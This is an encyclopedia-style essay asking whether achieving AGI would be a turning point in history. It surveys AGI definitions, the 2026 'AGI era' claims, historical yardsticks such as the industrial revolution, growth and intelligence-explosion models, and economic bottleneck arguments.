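# Whether achieving artificial general intelligence would be a turning point in history

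## What AGI is and how a turning point is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies are trying to build it. Reaching it would be a turning point in history if it caused a large, lasting and hard-to-reverse change in human affairs, so that events ran differently than they otherwise would have. Some people expect AGI to change the course of history as much as farming or industry did, or more. Others expect AGI to be a major technology that spreads over decades, as electricity did, and deny that reaching it would be an event.

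The two camps disagree about economics, politics and how AI improves. They also often mean different things by "AGI", and they seldom say how big or lasting a change would have to be to count as a turning point.

### Definitions of AGI

The term AGI caught on around the turn of the century. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recounts in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that researchers adopted it out of frustration with a field that had narrowed to single tasks, such as chess, at which the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. They wanted to return to the older goal of a broadly capable machine. For years afterwards, "general" didn't need to mean much more than "not narrow", because nobody had built anything close to such a machine.

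Definitions of AGI have multiplied since. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan sort them by whether they refer to AI's effects on the world, the system's inner workings, or its behaviour in tests.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by its effects, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Any AI that met this standard would matter, but Kapoor and Narayanan object that the standard describes the state of the world, so no laboratory could check a system against it. They give the example of medical research. Societies will not let AI systems run large experiments on people, so no AI system will do all of a medical researcher's job, however capable it is. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, adds in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the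 AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as "economically valuable" changes, since it depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

Other definitions concern what goes on inside the machine, such as whether it reasons, plans, learns and understands causes as people do. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, includes an early example by Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel in a list of competing definitions. It requires a program that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". Nobody knows how to observe such qualities directly, so researchers have used behaviour as a proxy, most famously in the Turing test, where a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Engineers have since built systems that pass behavioural tests without having the inner qualities researchers hoped for.

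Most current definitions of AGI are based on a system's performance rather than its internal workings. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed rating systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. Their grades run from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman", with separate ratings for narrow and general systems. They graded ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", meaning that across many kinds of nonphysical work it did about as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better. They did not say which tasks should count or how many a system must master to be general. A fixed list would create another problem, because developers train systems to do well on popular tests, and a system can pass a test without being much use outside it.

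One performance definition of AGI is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. This definition leaves open what effects AGI would have, which is useful when people are debating those effects. If AGI instead means AI that already outperforms people at most paid work, its arrival is a huge economic change by definition, and people can dispute little except when it will happen.

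The choice of definition mattered less when people expected AI to improve evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human. Such a system would meet all the definitions at about the same time. But AI capabilities are jagged, far above human level at some tasks and weak at others that people find easy, and Toner concludes that systems may meet some definitions long before others. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related concepts. The term was useful when AI was far from meeting any of the definitions, but it is confusing now that the best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

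### The "AGI era" claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Fried (2026) reported for Axios that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. "I think it might be about this model," Brockman said.

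Brockman was more guarded in other remarks. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to an account from The New Stack reproduced in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Asked if this amounted to a formal declaration of AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to the company's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote more bluntly that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

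Brockman emphasized one result, on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and lets it carry notes forward. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved the model's reasoning between steps. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. ARC Prize still declined to call the model AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

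Other specialists were doubtful too. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for language models, found the system impressive. But he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that success on ARC-AGI does not prove AGI, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

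Bauschard (2026), a writer on education, argues in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that Brockman's line was a historical claim and not a measurement, like saying that the first smartphone began the smartphone era although it lacked most of what later phones could do. That seems right, and it makes the line harder to check than any benchmark score, because whether an era began in September 2026 depends on what changes afterwards, by how much and for how long.

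### Size, persistence, contingency and speed

Four properties help determine whether a change is a turning point and what kind it is: how large it is, whether it lasts, whether it would have happened anyway, and how fast it comes. These properties do not always occur together.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, split the size of a change into breadth, meaning how many parts of life it touches, and extremity, meaning how large its effects are by the standards of its time. Nuclear weapons transformed war and relations between great powers but had far less effect on the economy. Economists do not generally count them as a general purpose technology, which is one with wide use, much room for improvement and many spillovers. Electricity, a standard example of a general purpose technology, changed almost every part of daily life.

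Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose testing persistence by whether a change is "practically irreversible". A change is irreversible if its effects last, if revoking it would be impossible or extremely costly, and if it creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent. They add "practically" because nobody can be sure what is irreversible in theory, so it is enough that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse the change once it has happened. Electricity meets this test because eliminating it would disrupt health care and trade and very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale. Nuclear weapons also meet it because, even if governments dismantled every warhead, the knowledge of how to build them would remain and would still affect how great powers weigh going to war with each other.

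A change can last without being large. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878 for typewriters, is now commonly thought a poor layout, but too many people and products depend on it for anyone to replace it. Economists call this lock-in. A vast event can also leave the long-run trend unchanged. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's people between 1345 and 1353, the highest share on his list of the deadliest catastrophes in recorded history, but he finds no lasting effect on world population or life expectancy.

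Contingency is the degree to which an outcome depends on a particular event or choice. It is the hardest of the four to establish, because we cannot observe what would have happened without that event or choice. Muehlhauser considers the possibility of "invisible" trajectory changes. An ancient disaster, for example, might have prevented an industrial revolution that was about to begin, and no chart would show it. He doubts that this happened. The Greco-Roman world had Heron's working steam engine, a geared analogue computer, and a few people, including Archimedes, who tested mathematical predictions by experiment. Still, no industrial revolution followed, presumably because other conditions were missing. Historians agree that an industrial revolution required several conditions at once, but they disagree about which ones.

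If that is correct, no single invention made the difference. Once the conditions were in place, industrialization might also have happened no matter who acted first, and a given inventor or country might have affected when and how it happened more than whether it did. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, which suggests that someone would have developed the weapon anyway. But who had it first, and when, mattered a great deal to the Second World War.

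People's ideas of AGI differ most sharply over speed, but a turning point doesn't have to be fast. An atomic explosion is unmistakable, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that the bomb also had an immediate effect, helping to end the Second World War quickly. The industrial revolution had no comparable moment. Annual growth averaged below 3%, and was remarkable because it continued for decades. A slow change can end up just as large as a fast one, but speed still matters to the people living through it, because a fast change gives governments, schools and workers less time to adjust.

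### Levels of transformative AI

Some researchers prefer the term "transformative AI" because it describes the size of an effect, whereas "AGI" describes a kind of system. Holden Karnofsky, who was then directing grants in this area, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Others have used "transformative" for far smaller effects, including that of current software on banks. To clear up the confusion, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone set out three levels, all of which require practically irreversible change.

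Narrowly transformative AI could bring such change mainly within one domain, such as warfare or education, as nuclear weapons did in war. Examples are mass surveillance and swarms of armed drones. Plain "transformative AI" could change most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One sign of it would be a rise in productivity across the economy. Radically transformative AI could also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as farming and industry did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think this highest level would most likely come from systems able to perform the majority of economically relevant tasks. Those systems might be a single human-level intelligence or many separate services that together cover the tasks, so on their account AI could be a turning point of the largest kind without anyone having built AGI.

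They also point out a weakness in their top level. Its two precedents are revolutions, which clusters of technologies brought about in combination with other social conditions, and there is no clear evidence that any single technology has ever caused change on that scale. They answer that AI may be less like one technology than like a method that yields a cluster of them, such as language processing, computer vision and robotics. The levels are also limited by referring to *potential* effects. This suits people planning for the future, but it means a system could qualify for the highest level before it had changed anything.

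### The technological Richter scale

Nate Silver, the statistician and election forecaster, gives a finer ranking of innovations in his book *On the Edge*. His scale is modeled on the Richter scale for earthquakes. Each level represents ten times the force of the one below, and innovations at that level are about a tenth as common as those one level down. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* reproduces Silver's description of the ten levels.

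| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
| 2 | An idea that someone carries out but never spreads | A slightly better way to brine a chicken |
| 3 | An idea that enters the official record | A patent or prototype |
| 4 | An invention that somebody pays for | A first commercial sale |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos; the leading brand of windshield wipers |
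| 6 | Disruption within a field, with some ripples beyond it | Post-it notes (6.0); the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of its decade, with measurable effects on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7); social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
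| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking the dominant position from humans |

Forecasters now use the scale to say how large they expect AI's effects to be, but its ratings are based on Silver's judgement, not measurement. Mowshowitz rejects Silver's rating of blockchain as a 7, and ran a poll in which it lost heavily to various technologies rated 6.

A deeper difficulty is that one number has to cover several criteria. Silver ranks nuclear weapons above electricity because, in terms of expected value, they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank them below electricity because their effects have stayed mostly within a few domains. Both rankings are defensible, since Silver considers what the weapons might still do and the other two consider how widely their effects have spread. The same ambiguity applies to AGI, because much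 of the argument is about outcomes that are possible but have not happened.

### The industrial revolution as a yardstick

For a change of the largest kind, the usual standard of comparison is the industrial revolution, which historians typically date in Britain from about 1760 to 1830. Luke Muehlhauser tried to measure how big it was, in a personal project that grew out of his work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He listed the main aspects of human well-being, including people's power to live as they choose, looked for estimates reaching back about three thousand years, and settled on six measures:

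- life expectancy at birth
- GDP per person
- the share of people in extreme poverty
- the energy that people capture as food, fuel and raw materials, in kilocalories per person per day
- war-making capacity
- the share of people living in a democracy

The historian Ian Morris's index of war-making capacity serves as a proxy for technology in general, on the reasoning that a society able to fly bombs to the other side of the world within hours can send people and goods there just as fast.

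On Muehlhauser's chart, all six lines run nearly flat from 1000 BCE and improve sharply soon after 1800. Before industry, average life expectancy ranged from perhaps 25 to 30 years. Its highest value between then and 2000 was about 36 years above the earlier peak. World GDP per person, in 1990 international dollars, stayed between 90 and 200 from ancient times to 1800, then reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. No other transition in recorded history shows a comparable change. Any steady exponential growth eventually looks like a sudden bend on an ordinary scale, but Muehlhauser mentions in a shorter summary that the turn also appears on a logarithmic scale.

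The chart gives a sense of scale for other kinds of progress. For example, Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States.

Some of the lines are less reliable than they look. For life expectancy and poverty, Muehlhauser drew the pre-industrial period as a gently rising line to represent what historians believe. The energy and war-making figures cover only the leading regions of East and West, and the democracy data begin in 1800. He found no long-run figures for happiness or social ties. He suspects that slavery, which he could not chart, followed a different path until about 1900. He also assumes that industry caused the turn, which he says is "quite plausibly wrong". None of these faults looks large enough to erase a more than thirtyfold rise in income, but they are good reasons to use the chart only to judge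 the size of the change and to look for its causes elsewhere.

British incomes grew slowly at first during the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts's estimates, as reported by the online economics library Econlib, put income per person in 1970 US dollars at about $400 in 1760, $430 in 1800, $500 in 1830 and $800 in 1860. Growth was less than 0.2% a year for the first forty years, about 0.5% for the next thirty and about 1.6% for the thirty after that. Over the classic period, from 1760 to 1830, average income rose by a quarter. Later studies described by the American Institute for Economic Research support similar timing. They found that living standards stagnated or fell somewhat in the second half of the eighteenth century, and that GDP per person then rose by 32% between 1800 and 1850.

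Crafts's figures and Muehlhauser's chart are compatible. A century takes up about a thirtieth of the width of a chart covering three thousand years, so a change spread over several generations looks like a sharp bend. A historian argues in the University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* that the choice of dates and of a regional, national or global view can radically change how one interprets the Industrial Revolution.

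The industrial revolution stood apart because growth did not stop. For many centuries before it, periods of falling income had cancelled out periods of rising income. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian whom Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote, calls it "a phase transition in economic history", after which the system no longer behaved as it had. It was therefore a turning point because of the size and persistence of the change, but hardly because of its speed. Someone looking only at British incomes in 1800 would have had little reason to suspect a turning point. By the same reasoning, neither modest growth in the early years of AGI nor a dramatic product launch would show whether a turning point had begun.

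Muehlhauser names farming as perhaps the best contender for a change of comparable size, but mostly leaves it aside because it came before written records and the data are poor. Farming also illustrates that a large change need not be a good one. Settled societies with marked inequality probably became much more common around the time farming began, and Karnofsky argues on the blog Cold Takes that they made life considerably worse for the average person, with no immediate benefit to make up for it.

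The table below applies the four criteria to farming, industry, electricity and nuclear weapons. The contingency entries depend more on judgement than the others. People took up farming independently in several parts of the world, and inventors in several countries were working on electric light and the telephone at the same time, so both changes would probably have happened without any particular person.

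| Change | Size | Persistence | Contingency | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Broad and extreme: large settled societies in place of foraging bands | Practically irreversible: foraging could not feed today's population | Probably low | Thousands of years |
| Industry | Broad and extreme: all six of Muehlhauser's measures turn | Two centuries of continued growth so far | Disputed: several conditions had to coincide | Slow for its first seventy years, then faster |
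| Electricity | Broad, but less extreme than industry as a whole | Practically irreversible: health care and trade depend on it | Probably low | Decades |
| Nuclear weapons | Extreme in war and diplomacy, slight in the economy | Practically irreversible: the knowledge remains | Mixed: high for the date and the first owner, lower for the weapon itself | Immediate once in use |

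## The view that AGI would speed up economic growth and discovery

The main economic case for AGI as a turning point is that it would raise the rate of economic growth, as industrialization did, and perhaps by more. New ideas let an economy get more output from the same labour and materials. People produce these ideas, so the number of researchers limits how fast they arrive. AGI would let computers and software do work that only people can do now, including research, so an economy could add researchers by spending its output on computers. Building a data centre takes a year or two, whereas raising and educating a scientist takes about 25 years. More researchers would produce more ideas, which would raise output and pay for still more researchers.

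Most economists accept that ideas drive long-run growth and that ideas have come from people. They disagree about whether a loop of this kind would speed up or fade, and about how much work machines would have to take over before it made a difference.

### Growth over the very long run

A version of the loop ran for most of human history. Better technology fed more people, who came up with more technology. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993 and found that growth rates had risen greatly over the last million years, roughly in proportion to population, as the philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A quantity whose growth rate rises in proportion to its size follows a hyperbola, which eventually becomes steeper than any exponential curve and would reach infinity on a particular date.

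The loop ended as countries grew rich and families had fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at about 2% a year and has fallen since. Kremer's model implies that if machines could do the work of people, extra output would again add minds, in the form of more machines.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. He allowed for random variation in growth, which let him check how surprising each period was. His median projection reached infinite output in 2047. Since infinite output is impossible, Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy is less stable over long periods than a century of steady growth suggests, rather than as a forecast.

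Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divided the same history into three growth modes, each with its own steady rate, in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) and later articles. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. It therefore grew nearly 300 times faster under farming than under hunting, and 60 times faster under industry than under farming. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought the most likely cause would be machines that can replace human labour.

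These models are weak evidence about AGI. Hanson's pattern has only two transitions. Figures for ancient output are partly guesswork, and a smooth curve through them may reflect the estimators' assumptions. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed the evidence in 2020, doubted that growth before the industrial revolution had accelerated as smoothly as the hyperbolic models require. Growth since the 1960s has not followed the curve either. The models do undercut the common assumption that 2% a year is an economy's natural growth rate. That rate has been normal in rich countries for less than two centuries.

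Holden Karnofsky built on this work in *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 essay series on his blog Cold Takes. The series centers on a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can do essentially everything human researchers do to advance science and technology. Such AI need not resemble a human mind or be good at anything else. Karnofsky argued that PASTA would restore the old feedback loop, in which more people produced more ideas and those ideas supported more people, with AI systems taking the place of the additional people. He argued that this could compress centuries of invention into years or decades. He put the chance of AI this transformative at more than 10% by 2036, about half by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

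One essay in Karnofsky's series replies to people who find these ideas too strange to take seriously. If the world economy kept growing at 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size, a multiple larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth at today's pace must therefore end within a time that is short compared with the history of farming. Karnofsky concluded that we already live in an unusual time, whatever happens with AI. The arithmetic is right, but it is equally compatible with growth slowing down, so the case for acceleration needs other evidence.

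### The idea equation

Economists often describe the production of ideas with an equation that Charles Jones, now at Stanford, introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

- **A** is the level of technology, or the stock of useful ideas.
- **dA/dt** is how much A rises per unit of time.
- **R** is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant for the general productivity of research.
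- **λ** (lambda) is the return to having more researchers at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1 they fall short of that, because they duplicate each other's work.
- **φ** (phi) is the effect of past ideas on the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries help and negative if the easy ones have gone and the rest are harder to find.

Dividing by A, the level of technology, gives its growth rate, δ · R^λ · A^(φ−1), where R is the number of researchers. If φ is below 1 and R stays fixed, growth slows as A rises. Countries have kept growth going by hiring more researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an estimate that research effort grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015.

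Now suppose that research effort grows in proportion to technology, so that R = kA for some constant k. This could happen if AGI did the research and each doubling of technology paid for twice as many AI researchers. The equation becomes

dA/dt = δ · k^λ · A^(λ+φ)

and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). If λ + φ exceeds 1, the growth rate rises with every advance. If it equals 1, growth is steady, and if it is below 1, growth slows. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the one before.

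If φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, their sum is 1.1 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If λ is 0.35 instead, the sum is 0.85 and each doubling takes about 11% more time than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes ten years.

| λ (with φ = 0.5) | λ + φ | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 5.4 years | 75 years |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 10 years | 100 years |
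| 0.35 | 0.85 | 25.5 years | 167 years |

In the top row, technology would reach infinity after about 149 years, so the equation must fail before then. The table also shows that a loop just above the threshold starts slowly, and for the first few doublings it would be hard to tell from a loop just below it.

Published values for the economy as a whole are far below the threshold. MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and a value of φ equivalent to −1.4, because research in most fields has become much harder. These add up to −0.65, so progress would gradually slow if each doubling of technology at most doubled the number of researchers.

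MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that cheaper computing and better software could speed up progress by causing a surge in the number of AI systems doing research. In what they call a conservative case, the effective number of these AI researchers grows fivefold a year for the decade after AI research effort matches the human total. By the end of that decade, technology reaches about 50 times its starting level, an advance that would otherwise take more than 300 years. Their result depends heavily on the surge, which multiplies the AI research workforce by nearly ten million.

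The other way is for machines to make more machines. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, who set out the main models in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), consider an economy in which capital can do every task in producing goods. Output is then technology multiplied by capital, and part of the output becomes new capital. Labour no longer limits output, so the growth rate keeps rising as long as technology improves. If machines also do all the research and past ideas make new ones easier to find (φ above 0), output in the model becomes infinite in finite time.

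### The intelligence explosion

The idea equation also applies to AI research itself, where each advance could feed much more directly into the next. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

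Recent work on the idea focuses on software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods behind a model. A company that finds a better algorithm can use it almost immediately on the chips it already has, while better chips require new factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore examines what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research and the supply of computing hardware stayed fixed.

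AGI would first sharply increase the size of the workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, estimates the increase. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day, and a model produces about 500,000 when it does a research task that would take a person a day. That makes the computers equivalent to about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. Frontier AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's models, and Forethought warns that the first ones might have to think for far longer than a person to do the same work.

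Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months, and in the model the software's efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

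Forethought measures the balance with a quantity called r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. In terms of the idea equation, r = λ/(1−φ), so r is greater than 1 exactly when λ + φ is greater than 1. In the table above, r is 1.2 in the accelerating case and 0.7 in the slowing case.

The most direct estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compares past improvements in AI software with the growth of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli compares several estimates, including one for computer vision by Davidson and Houlden (2025) and one for chess programs by Erdil and colleagues (2024). He adds his own, which is mainly about the computing power needed to run language models, while most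 of the others concern training.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
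| Forethought | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1. The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill had to estimate research effort from the number of people publishing papers in a field. Chan and colleagues point out that software improved during years when companies were also buying far more computing power. Some of the progress credited to software may have depended on those purchases, in which case r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements after a model's initial training, which have been large.

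The value of r shows whether progress speeds up but not how fast. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields and find that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. However, their average value of λ is 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. With λ = 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would still happen in just under two years.

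Software could improve dramatically even if progress kept slowing. Forethought works through a case in which r is 0.7 and software first doubles in a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in under a year.

Tadepalli objects that most of these models treat many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. That would imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, or how much AI research a given amount of computing power yields, from capability, or the share of research tasks that AI can do. Both have to improve fast enough, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, a fixed supply of computing power has to cover more and more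 tasks.

Tadepalli measures capability by the length of task that AI models can complete, using results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He finds that capability is probably growing fast enough and that efficiency is on the borderline. When he ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect what researchers happen to have published about past progress. The runs are more useful for showing that uncertainty about efficiency affects the outcome more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

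Experiments and training runs could also slow the loop. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. If small experiments are a good guide to large models, it might. Nobody has settled which is true. Training a leading model can also take three months or more. Ord shows that progress cannot head towards infinity on a fixed date unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero, however large the improvements are. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without such a date. A minimum training time would therefore rule out the most extreme curves but leave room for an explosion in Good's sense.

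AI companies already use their models for much of their own research, but Chan and colleagues judge that the gains are not yet large enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

### Bottlenecks

The main objection to predictions of explosive growth is that progress in some activities is worth little if others stay slow. Even if there were an intelligence explosion, the rest of the economy would still need buildings, electricity, medical trials and people who trust each other enough to do business.

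Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. For example, machines made food so cheap that farming is now a small part of output in rich countries, and further improvements to tractors hardly affect growth. Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, arguing that growth is limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve.

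A model with two inputs shows how strong the effect can be. Let X be the work that AI can do and Z everything else. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. At 0 the economy needs them in fixed proportions, and at 1 or above it can make do with very little of either. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/X + 0.5/Z)

In the formula Y = 1 / (0.5/X + 0.5/Z), Y is economic output, X is the input AI supplies, and Z is everything else the economy needs. If X and Z both start at 1, Y is 1. Multiplying X by 100 raises Y to 1.98, and even an unlimited X only doubles output to 2. If AI's share of the weight is 90%, the formula becomes 1 / (0.9/X + 0.1/Z), and the limit is 10.

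The limits are lower still if inputs are harder to substitute for one another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of 0.3, at which unlimited output of 90% of the inputs multiplies total output by only 2.7. They apply the same formula to today's economy. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would make the United States at most about 2% richer at an elasticity of 0.5 or below. Cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. An unlimited amount of that work would raise output by 18% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5, and would more than triple it at 0.75.

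The history of computing gives some reason to doubt that AI would quickly speed up economic growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites Charles Jones's comparison of computing power with economic growth. An ordinary desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy has kept growing at about 2% a year. Someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might well have expected a transformed economy and mass unemployment.

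Aghion and colleagues add that some bottlenecks would remain even if AI could do everything people do. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get. Useful ideas may also be running out. Aghion and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI would be better at finding ideas but would not change which ones there are to find.

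Jones and Tonetti modeled how these forces might develop over time. In their model, machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research, which leads to more ideas and further automation. They ran it with two sets of assumptions.

In one scenario, AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950. Economic growth rises slowly, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless there are essential tasks that machines can never do.

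In the slower scenario, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines eventually take over every task or only 97% of them. After that, growth explodes if machines take over everything. Otherwise, it eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves become more productive, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

### Replies to the bottleneck argument

The limits of two and ten in the simple model assume that AI's share of the work stays fixed. People who expect fast growth reply that the share would keep rising. At an elasticity of 0.5, increasing the share from 90% to 99% raises the limit from ten to a hundred. AGI would by definition be able to do nearly all cognitive work, and it could help design robots for much of the rest. In one version of Aghion and colleagues' model, superintelligent AI speeds up progress in physical tasks and output explodes.

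In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones writes that growth would accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links, his term for bottlenecks, are automated, which delays the large gains. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does and therefore forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

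Another reply is that these supposedly modest limits are enormous by historical standards. At 2% a year, incomes take about 116 years to rise tenfold. If AGI brought a tenfold rise within 30 years, growth would average 8% a year for a generation. China has grown that fast while catching up with richer countries, but no country at the technological frontier has. On Muehlhauser's figures, world income per person rose a little more than thirtyfold between 1800 and 2000, so a tenfold rise would be about two thirds of that change on a logarithmic scale. This reply seems right if AI's share of the work reaches 90%. With a share of half, or an elasticity of 0.3, the gains would be large but not on the scale of the industrial revolution.

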